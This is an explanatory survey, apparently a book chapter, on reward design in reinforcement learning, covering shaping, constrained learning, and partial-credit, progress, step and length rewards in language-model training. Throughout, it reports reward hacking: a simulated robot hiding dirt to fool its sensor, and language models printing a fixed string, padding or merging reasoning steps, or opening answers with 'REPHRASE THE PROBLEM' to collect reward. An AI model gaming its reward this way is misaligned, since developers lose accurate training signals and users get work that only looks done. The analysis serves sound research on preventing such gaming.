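A weight of 0.2 is best for both agents. The search rejects the full bonus for the agent that plans three steps ahead, even though it would give that agent a very high shaped return. The outer level never uses the shaped return, so it cannot select a bonus just for increasing that return.

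Singh and colleagues' optimal reward problem has the same two levels, with fitness as the outer score. Booth and colleagues' experiment with 5,196 reward functions was also a search of this kind. For a discount factor of 0.99, the best function they found gave −0.05 for every hungry step and 0.5 for every other step. For a factor of 0.5, the best gave −1 for every hungry step, 0 when the agent was fed but thirsty and 1 when it was neither. They compared the best function for each setting with the top three from another setting, and it did significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons. Programs that search for a reward usually fix it before choosing the other settings, but Booth and colleagues suggest that searching for both together might work better.

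Trying every reward function takes a lot of computing time. Booth and colleagues trained 51,960 agents for each setting of Q-learning. The neural-network algorithms needed 3 to 11 minutes per agent, so the same search would have taken one machine 108 to 397 days. They therefore tested only 107 functions with those algorithms. In 2020, Hu and colleagues reduced the computing time with a method that learns the weight of a given shaping reward during training, alternating between updating the policy and updating the weight.

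### A second agent that decides when to shape

Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, leave the shaping to another learner. Their system, ROSA, has one agent called the Controller, which learns the task, and another called the Shaper, which learns when to give the Controller extra rewards and how large to make them. At each step:

1. Both agents observe the state, and the Controller chooses an action.
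2. The Shaper decides whether to switch its shaping reward on.
3. If the switch is off, the Controller receives only the task reward.
4. If the switch is on, the Shaper picks a number a, and the Controller also receives a minus the Shaper's previous number divided by γ.

The subtraction makes the Shaper take back what it has paid. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.9 and the Shaper picks 0, 2, 3 and 0 on four successive steps. The Controller's shaping rewards are then:

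| Step | Shaper's number | Shaping reward | Discounted to the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 − 2/0.9 = 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 − 3/0.9 = −3.33 | −2.43 |

The last column adds up to 0. The Controller receives extra reward early and has it deducted later, much as with a potential function, and Mguni and colleagues prove that the best policy for the task stays the same. The additions and deductions cancel only if the Controller receives the final deduction before the shaping ends.

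The Shaper receives the Controller's reward, plus a bonus when the Controller enters a state it has rarely visited. It also receives a fixed penalty each time it switches the shaping on, which encourages it to shape only where this helps. The penalty is 1 in the published formula, so a designer would have to rescale it for a task like the corridor, where the true return from the start is at most 0.81.

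Mguni and colleagues report that ROSA outperformed earlier shaping methods on difficult tasks with sparse rewards. Its advantage over Hu and colleagues' method is that it needs no shaping reward in advance, and both agents learn at the same time. The designer still has to supply the task reward, because the Shaper learns from it too.

### Limits in place of penalties

Many shaping terms are penalties for behaviour that a designer wants to discourage. A penalty sets a price, and an agent will pay it whenever the behaviour earns more than it costs. With a constraint, the designer instead states how much of the behaviour is acceptable. The agent then has to

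maximise J(π) while keeping C(π) ≤ K

where J is the expected return of policy π, C is its expected cost, such as the number of crashes per trip, and K is the limit.

A common way to train such an agent is to use a penalty whose weight λ adjusts itself:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − K))

Here η is a small step size. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is within it. A limit on crashes is easier to discuss than a penalty weight for them, because a regulator can say how many crashes per million kilometres are acceptable. The constraint does not solve the parked-car problem, though, since a car that never moves meets any limit.

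*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* uses a simpler version with a fixed weight of 2. The simulated robot earns 1 from its dirt sensor for each unit of dirt it removes from view. It receives a penalty of 1, multiplied by the weight, when it covers dirt with a rug or still holds undelivered dirt at the end. Hiding dirt therefore earns 1 − 2 = −1, but with a weight of 0.5 it would earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

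In this environment, the cost measures exactly how far the sensor is wrong:

gain on the sensor = units delivered + cost

Every unit that disappears from the sensor's view either reaches the bin or adds 1 to the cost. If a designer stopped each episode before the cost could exceed K, deliveries could never fall more than K below the sensor's gain. For example, a gain of 3 with a K of 1 would guarantee at least two deliveries.

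The experiment did not test a hard limit of this kind. The agent trained with the penalty made 2 out of 4 deliveries, compared with 0 for the agent trained without it. But the penalised agent also learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning and trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed. The published totals also seem inconsistent. Both agents apparently started from the same layout and finished with a sensor reading of 23, yet their reported gains are 2 and 3.

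A bigger limitation is that the designer had to know the tricks in advance. The cost covers hiding and hoarding dirt because the experimenter had built an environment where those were the only ways to cheat. In a real house, a robot might find another way to fool the sensor that the cost does not cover.

### Deriving a reward from stated objectives

All these methods need a reference criterion, and two proposals from 2026 describe how to write one. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) start with a list of everything a person wants from a task and ask why each item matters. Someone planning car journeys, for example, might want to avoid both traffic and roadworks to save time. The designer then looks for a measure of each underlying aim, such as the length of the trip in seconds.

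The remaining step is to weight the measurements, which Shi and Knox do by asking the person to choose between invented outcomes. Suppose the person cares only about time and money. If they would pay $4 but not $8 to arrive ten minutes earlier, a minute is worth between 40 and 80 cents to them. The next question should be about $6, which halves that range. With more than two measurements, each answer also rules out some of the possible weights.

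This procedure starts from ends, but it can still let means into the reward. To reduce measurement, Shi and Knox let a designer drop an outcome from the reward if the reward already includes all of its causes. If speed and following distance were the only causes of collisions, the designer could measure those and leave collisions out. The resulting reward would specify how the car should drive, which Knox and colleagues warn against. Shi and Knox also allow extra shaping terms when the reward gives too little signal for learning. One of their sample measurements for collisions is peak acceleration, which would penalize a car that brakes hard to avoid a crash. They have not tested the framework experimentally.

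Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, did test a similar method, EARS. Two copies of a language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a few measurable features. EARS then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features. It asks about the pair on which the remaining candidate reward functions disagree most, and uses the answers to learn the features' weights.

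Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried EARS on simulated pandemic rules, insulin treatment and motorway traffic. In each case, they had a true reward function and measured how closely the learned reward ranked 500 sample runs in the same order, again using Kendall's tau. In one version of the test, a language model read a description of the objectives and answered the questions. They compared the result with simply asking a language model to write the reward from the same description. For insulin treatment, with a description that a careful person might plausibly write, the results were:

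| True objective | Reward written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to reduce health risks | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Mainly to reduce cost and the risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 |

A tau of 0.27 means the two rewards rank about 64% of pairs of runs the same way, and a tau of 0.85 means about 93%. Each tau is an average over only three repetitions, and the 0.27 is especially uncertain. EARS did worse than direct writing on one of the traffic objectives.

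No people answered questions in these tests, so it remains unknown whether a doctor or patient could compare such invented outcomes sensibly. The sample runs also came from agents trained on the true reward. A learned reward may rank those runs well but fail on the stranger behaviour that an agent would discover by training on the learned reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test this by training agents on the learned rewards.

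### When the reference criterion is wrong

Keeping the reference criterion fixed protects it from a bad shaping reward but does nothing to correct mistakes in the criterion itself. The cleaning experiment shows how small the warning signs can be. Before training any agents, the experimenter wrote two policies by hand and ran them in 20 random layouts:

| Policy | Average sensor score | Average units delivered |
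|---|---|---|
| Hides all the dirt | 24.0 | 0 |
| Carries dirt to the bin | 23.9 | 3.6 |

If a two-level search used the sensor score as its outer criterion, it would select the policy that hides the dirt. Fading out a bonus would leave the robot with the sensor's reward, and nothing in that reward would train a Shaper to guide the robot to the bin.

A more thorough search makes such a mistake more likely to matter. Suppose that one reward function in 1,000 produces an agent that exploits a flaw in the outer score, and that exploiting the flaw always earns the top score. A designer who tries ten reward functions has about a 1% chance of including such a reward function. A program that tries 5,196 has a chance of over 99%, and if it includes one, it will select it. A more thorough search can therefore produce a worse agent even though the reported score goes up.

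Booth and colleagues could avoid this problem because their grid world has an agreed true score, and they acknowledge that many tasks do not. The measures that regulators use for driving are also incomplete. California requires companies to report how far their cars travel between disengagements, which occur when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues note that this figure ignores how difficult the roads were. A company could improve it by choosing easier routes, or by telling safety drivers to intervene less often, which could lead to more collisions.

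Knox and colleagues suggest reading the distance between disengagements alongside the distance between collisions. That would expose a company whose drivers intervened too rarely, but the two figures still leave out most of the things they list that may matter on a drive, such as fuel and the passengers' comfort. When Knox and colleagues wrote their audit, they had found no research on measuring how well such a score matches what the people affected by it want.

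## Partial credit in the training of language models

Developers who train language models on mathematics and programming can use a program to check whether a final answer is right, which designers of driving systems cannot do. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model whose reasoning training relied on rewards from fixed rules. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the rules compared answers with known ones, ran code, and checked that the model marked off its reasoning in the required format.

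A language model writes a response piece by piece. The text so far is the state, the next piece is the action, and the reward usually comes only at the end, so it is as sparse as the reward in the corridor. A common training algorithm, GRPO, has the model make several attempts at the same problem and gives each attempt the score

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

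GRPO then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If every attempt fails, all the scores are 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails eight attempts in a row 66% of the time. If one of the eight passes, it scores 2.65 and the others score −0.38 each, whether they nearly succeeded or made no progress.

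Developers often give partial credit for the share of tests passed, progress on a long task or good reasoning steps. They also penalize length and drift from the starting model. To tell whether such a term is part of the goal or only aids learning, one can ask whether users would care about what it measures even if that had no effect on correctness.

### Credit for the share of tests passed

A program that passes 84% of its tests is usually still broken. Partial credit for the share of tests passed is therefore normally a way to help the model learn, while the goal is a program that passes them all.

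Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested whether it does aid learning. They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems, with 16 attempts per problem at each step. One version of each model received 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, and the other received the share of tests passed. They ran one of the models with a second algorithm, RLOO, as well as GRPO. The table gives the percentage of 403 new problems that each version solved fully, in one attempt and in at least one of 16:

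| Model and algorithm | One attempt: all-or-nothing | One attempt: share of tests | 16 attempts: all-or-nothing | 16 attempts: share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

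In the first row, partial credit sped up early learning but did not reliably improve the final result. Li and colleagues also tried giving partial credit for the first third of training and all-or-nothing rewards after that. This is much like fading out a bonus. The result, 40.6% in one attempt and 57.8% in 16, was almost the same as without partial credit.

A search for the cause covered 392 problems where every attempt in a group had failed. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, sorted the failed programs into those that needed only small repairs and those that took the wrong approach. Both kinds occurred in 318 problems, and in 116 of these the best wrong-approach program passed more tests than the best repairable one. In one example, a brute-force program passed 84% of its tests before running out of time, while a program with a better approach scored lower because of a logical error. GRPO would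 make the brute-force program more likely and the better approach less likely. These results depend on DeepSeek-R1's judgement, but they fit the finding that updates from these groups barely changed the probability of a correct solution.

Rewarding a model for code that merely runs can make it worse at solving problems. *Agnostics* (2025) gave a model a reward of 0.2 for code that ran without an error but produced wrong output. The model learned to collect this reward, sometimes by writing a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". It solved fewer problems than a model trained without partial credit.

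*SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a more generous scale. Code that parses earns 0.2, code that runs without an error earns 0.4, and code that prints anything earns 0.6. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. A model whose programs always print "0" would average at least 0.6, more than a model that solves half its problems and writes code that doesn't parse for the rest.

Some designs reduce the reward for such behaviour. *RefineRL* (2026) squares the share of tests a program passes before its first failure, so passing half earns 0.25 instead of 0.5. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), programs earn credit for printed messages such as "loaded data" that mark completed stages. A separate copy of the model inserts the messages, because an agent that wrote its own could print them without doing the work.

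### Rewarding progress on long tasks

If the share of tests passed is a poor measure of progress, a designer can try to build a better one. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) tried this in *TEV* for tasks that take an AI agent many steps, such as turning six months of messy retail records into a clean database. Their collection has 1,170 training tasks across seven areas of computing and mathematics.

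A program builds each task backwards from its solution. It first generates a complete and correct "latent world", such as a shop's true customers, products and sales. It then writes this world out as files and damages them in known ways, for instance by duplicating records. The agent has to repair the damage. The program has the correct result of every stage, so it can measure the agent's progress after each turn without a human or an AI judge.

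The measure of progress, Φ, is a weighted sum of the stages' scores and runs from 0 to 1. A stage cannot score higher than any stage it depends on. Suppose loading the data has a weight of 0.3, building the sales table 0.3 and writing the summary 0.4. If the agent loads the data perfectly, gets half the sales table right and writes a summary that looks perfect, the summary's score is capped at 0.5 because it depends on the table. Φ is then 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.65.

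At each turn the agent receives a quarter of the change in Φ, and it receives a further 1 if it submits work that passes a strict check. Over a whole attempt this adds up to

R = (1 if the attempt passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × final Φ

A passing attempt has a Φ of 1 and earns 1.25. A failed attempt earns at most 0.25, even if the agent finishes the work but never submits it.

The changes in Φ resemble potential-based shaping, but the theorem that such shaping leaves the best policy unchanged requires the final potential to be 0. The shaping rewards of every failed attempt would then add up to the same total, and GRPO would again have no differences in reward to compare within a group of failures. Hu and colleagues therefore keep the final Φ and acknowledge that this changes the objective.

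They also try to make Φ hard to exploit. A task enters the collection only if fourteen kinds of cheating, such as submitting empty files or copying the input, all score 0. Destroying finished work lowers Φ, and the code that measures progress is separate from the code that decides whether an attempt passes.

In a check on 12 versions of the retail task, an untrained and a trained model each made eight attempts per version. None of the 192 attempts passed, so a pass-or-fail reward would have taught the models nothing. Φ varied within all 24 groups of eight attempts.

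Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes, with 24 attempts per task. Their main test was 18 computing and mathematics tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. They also used parts of Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0, and the whole of the easier Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table gives the share of attempts that fully solved a task:

| Starting model | Test | Before training | After training |
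|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Agents' Last Exam, 18 tasks | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Agents' Last Exam, 18 tasks | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Terminal-Bench 3.0, 22 tasks | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 18 tasks | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Terminal-Bench 3.0, 22 tasks | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 18 tasks | 0.29 | 0.37 |

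The paper's main claim is that the trained 27B model matches GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on Agents' Last Exam. This is true if each model gets five attempts per task and needs only one success, since all three then solve 5 of the 18 tasks. The 27B model solved 3 before training, and both tasks it gained were in mathematics and science. On single attempts, it succeeds 16% of the time, compared with 28% for the other two.

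These gains combine the effects of new tasks and a new reward. To separate them, Hu and colleagues trained the 9B model on the same tasks with different rewards:

| Reward | Average graded score | Tasks solved in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.25 | 1 of 18 |
| Pass or fail only | 0.25 | 1 of 18 |
| Pass or fail, plus changes in Φ | 0.29 | 2 of 18 |
| Pass or fail, plus Φ itself at every turn | 0.29 | 1 of 18 |

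The progress reward helped, but the only evidence that it helps the model finish tasks is one additional completed task. The graded score also gives partial credit, so a higher score may only mean that the model fails at a later stage. The clearer benefit is that each training step used less compute, 9.0 GPU-hours with the progress reward compared with 16.7 with pass or fail only.

The scheme in the last row rewards the agent at every turn it remains in a good state, which mistakenly treats a means as an end. Agents trained this way took longer and more often ran out of space before submitting their work.

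### Ranking attempts and ranking policies

Hu and colleagues give up policy invariance but keep the rule that any passing attempt scores higher than any failed one. That rule ranks individual attempts, but training raises a policy's average reward, and a policy that passes less often than another can still have a higher average.

Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure earns its partial score. Policy A passes half the time and scores 0.2 when it fails. Policy B never passes and always scores 0.7. Every pass outscores every failure, yet B has the higher average, because A averages only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. This could happen on SecureCodeRL's scale, where code that parses but crashes scores 0.2 and code that passes a quarter of its tests scores 0.7.

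The scoring in *TEV* avoids this particular reversal because failures earn so little. If the partial scores are values of Φ, the averages become:

| Policy | Pass rate | Φ when it fails | Average reward in *TEV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.2 | 0.650 |
| B | 0% | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| C | 10% | 0.2 | 0.170 |

Policy A now beats B easily. But policy C, which is like A except that it passes only 10% of the time, still loses to B.

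Hu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and work out when it can occur. If progress has weight λ, the less successful policy can have the higher average only if the pass rates differ by less than λ/(1 + λ), which is 20 percentage points for their λ of 0.25. Its failures must also come much closer to completion than the other policy's.

A margin of 20 points gives little protection on tasks this hard. The untrained 27B model passed 3.2% of the training tasks with one attempt at each, so nearly all differences in pass rate early in training fall within the margin.

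The training method does not remove the problem either. If a single model sometimes works like B and sometimes like C, subtracting the group's average from each reward leaves B's approach ahead by the same amount, so training tends to strengthen it. A smaller λ would narrow the margin, to about one point at λ = 0.01. But dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, cancels λ in any group where every attempt fails. Hu and colleagues note that progress is then the whole objective for that group.

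The reversal may be temporary. A model that reliably gets 70% of the way may be closer to learning the last stages than one that occasionally succeeds by luck, and a model that always passes still gets the highest reward. But if the last stages are beyond the model's ability, training could leave the model with B's approach when C's would have been more useful. Hu and colleagues argue that any such distortion would appear in their pass rates, which did not fall overall. With so few tasks, though, a small distortion might not show up in those rates.

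This system includes progress in the training objective, but a task still counts as done only if it passes the strict check. A customer who can use a partly repaired database might want progress to count in its own right, while one who needs a correct database would treat Φ as an aid to learning and choose C over B.

### Rewards for reasoning steps

The latent world supplies the correct result of each stage, but a model can solve a mathematics problem in many ways. Developers often train a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step of the reasoning.

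*DeepSeek-R1*'s developers tried rewarding individual steps early on and gave it up. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), they found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. They also held that a model-based reward for steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that the reward model would need repeated retraining.

Even the formula for combining the step scores can create an incentive to use fewer or more steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reward for a step as log q, where q is the estimated probability that the step is correct. At q = 0.9, each step adds about −0.105 to the total, so the formula favours solutions with fewer steps. If the reward were q itself, each step would add 0.9, which would favour solutions with more steps.

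Models exploit incentives to write fewer steps and incentives to write more. In *Stop Summation* (2025), one way of calculating the scores penalised answers with more steps, and the model learned to write a single very long step. In *ScalePRM* (2025), 40% of the reward came from the average score of the steps, so models split simple operations into many trivial ones. An answer with three correct steps and one wrong step averages 0.75. Splitting each correct step into three raises the average to 0.9 without correcting the mistake.

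Adding a check of the final answer does not always prevent a collapse. *Stop Summation* combined such a check with doubled step rewards, and accuracy dropped sharply at training step 365. In *ScalePRM*, training with a learned outcome reward also collapsed, after about 400 steps, so some of the trouble comes from using a learned judge at all.

Step rewards can also fail to help. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested many designs on three sizes of model and found none effective. But a crude reward does not always lead to crude gaming. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model earned 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning. It wrote about six on average, and its correct answers had more lines and more arithmetic than its incorrect ones, so it was not just padding. The paper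 notes that subtler exploits remain possible.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) state in *Rewarding Progress* that step rewards should serve the final answer. A model may need to write trivial or even incorrect steps to reach a solution, so they reward each step for its progress rather than its correctness. They measure progress by how much the step changes the chance that a second model, the prover, would go on to solve the problem.

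Suppose the prover's chance of success is 0.3 at the start, rises to 0.5 after one step, falls to 0.4 after another, and reaches 1 with the correct answer. The step rewards are the changes in that chance, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.6, which add up to 0.7. If the answer is wrong, the chance ends at 0 and the rewards add up to −0.3, whatever the steps in between. As with a potential, the total depends only on the start and the end, so it ranks complete answers by correctness alone. However, Setlur and colleagues' training update credits each step only with its own change, so this sum does not guarantee that training preserves the ranking of policies.

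The choice of prover matters a great deal. If the prover is the model in training, the step rewards add nothing to the outcome reward. A prover that is too weak fails from everywhere and one that is too strong succeeds from everywhere, so neither can tell a good step from a bad one. One way to get a suitable prover is to give the model K tries and count a success if any try is correct. If its chance of success is 10% after a good step and 2% after a bad one, the prover's chances are:

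| Tries | After the good step | After the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In experiments with two models, of 2 and 9 billion parameters, adding progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7% over training with the outcome reward alone. Training with progress rewards also matched the outcome reward's accuracy in about a sixth as much training. Accuracy improved even though the prover's scores came from a learned model that stayed fixed during training, so DeepSeek's claim that such models "inevitably" lead to reward hacking is too strong for runs of this size. It may still hold for much longer ones.

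Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding each step for the prover's chance of success after it, instead of for the change in that chance. The model then began its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". That step made no progress, but it earned a reward because the prover could still solve the problem afterwards. Correct answers would have earned more, but the model kept using this step instead.

Setlur and colleagues thus treat step rewards as an aid, but for a teacher who wants a valid explanation, or a scientist who has to rely on a derivation, sound reasoning is part of the goal. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that a reward for the final answer cannot distinguish a derived answer from one the model found by guessing and checking. It conjectures that such rewards encourage guessing, and suggests penalising the process as well. A process reward used for that purpose should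 measure whether the steps are valid, which Setlur and colleagues chose not to measure.

### Length penalties

Length penalties are more plausibly part of the objective, because long answers cost more money and take longer even when they are correct. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) includes brevity in its aim of "accurate answers while minimizing token usage". A length penalty can therefore belong in the objective, like the fuel cost of a drive, if its weight matches what users would pay for a shorter answer.

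Many of the formulas don't seem to reflect how much of users' time a long answer takes. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common one, in which a correct answer earns 1 − γ × length and a wrong answer earns 0. Here γ is a small penalty weight, not a discount factor. A long wrong answer takes as much of users' time as a long correct one, but this formula reduces the reward only for the correct one.

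*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) used a test reward equal to correctness minus the fraction of the maximum length used, whether or not the answer was right. Suppose a model can think for half the maximum length and succeed with probability q, or guess at once and succeed 10% of the time. Under this reward, thinking scores q − 0.5 on average and guessing scores about 0.1, so thinking is better only if q is above 0.6. If the same penalty applies only to correct answers, thinking scores 0.5q on average and is better whenever q is above 0.2.

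*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compares the two arrangements in training. The model was more accurate and gave shorter answers when the length reward applied only to correct answers.

*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a harsher rule, which gives 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for one that exceeds the length limit. On a hard problem, the model might either find the answer in time, with probability q, or run over the limit. If we ignore the smaller penalty for length within the limit, a correct answer earns 1, so trying earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average. When q is below one half, the model does better by giving a quick wrong answer, which few users would prefer to a serious attempt.

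Other methods adjust the length penalty to the model's ability. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes one that switches the penalty off when accuracy falls and another that continually changes the penalty's weight according to accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports much shorter answers with nearly the same performance when the penalty applied only to problems the model already solved reliably. How much waiting inconveniences a user does not depend on how well the model is doing in training, so by the reasoning Knox and colleagues applied to collisions, these changing weights belong to the solution method even if brevity itself is a goal.

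A length penalty can also improve accuracy. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), adding one made a model that looked for flaws in stories more accurate and more concise. Developers could therefore use a length penalty just to improve accuracy, but they should then judge the result by accuracy alone. If they also want brevity, they need to say how much accuracy they would give up for it.

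### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

The last common addition concerns the model's probabilities. Training starts from a model π₀ that already writes fluent text, and many developers penalise the new model π for moving away from it. They maximise

J(π) = average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the responses x that the new model generates. It is 0 if the two models are identical and grows as the new model assigns more probability to responses that were unlikely under the old one. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike an ordinary shaping reward F(s, a, s′), the penalty for a response depends on how likely the current policy is to produce it, so the theorem on potential-based shaping does not directly apply.

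Korbak and colleagues, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), argue that the penalty helps to define what training is for. The policy that maximises J is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Maximising J is the same as bringing π as close as possible to π*. On this reading, the starting model is a prior belief about good text, the reward is new evidence, and π* is the updated belief. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak's thesis, says that this explains where the penalty comes from. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for agents that act over many steps.

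Suppose a model can give one wrong answer or either of two correct ones, and β is 0.5:

| Response | Reward | Probability at the start | Probability under π* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Correct, in plain English | 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Correct, in a mixture of languages | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

A model that always gives the third response would be optimal without the penalty. The penalty keeps the plain English answer five times as likely as the mixed one, although both receive the same reward. It also leaves the wrong answer with a probability of 0.24, which is undesirable in a task with a reliable check. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces that probability to about 0.0001 and keeps the five-to-one ratio.

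Others treat the penalty mainly as a way to keep training under control. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) takes Korbak and colleagues' result seriously but doubts that an explicit penalty matters much in practice. It cites experiments by Gao and colleagues, who compared the penalty with stopping training once the model had drifted a certain distance. For the same drift, the penalty produced a higher score on the proxy reward but no more true reward. Stopping early is part of the method, so the comparison favours treating the penalty as a stabiliser too. It does not refute Korbak and colleagues' mathematical result, which describes where training would end if it ran to completion.

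Some recent work drops the penalty, including Li and colleagues' comparison of test rewards and Hu and colleagues' *TEV*. *TEV* still limits how far the model can move in a single update, but the limit is measured from a recent version of the model, not from the starting model π₀. Many small updates can still take the model any distance from π₀, so the limit belongs to the algorithm and does not tie the final policy to π₀.

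A developer can classify the penalty by imagining a model that earns a higher reward but writes very differently from the starting model. If the developer would accept that model, the penalty only steadies the training. If they would reject it because the starting model has qualities that the reward leaves out, the penalty stands in for part of the objective. The first version of DeepSeek's model, trained only on correctness and format, mixed languages and was hard to read. A developer who cares about readability could rely on the penalty to preserve some of it, or could measure it directly as part of the reward.
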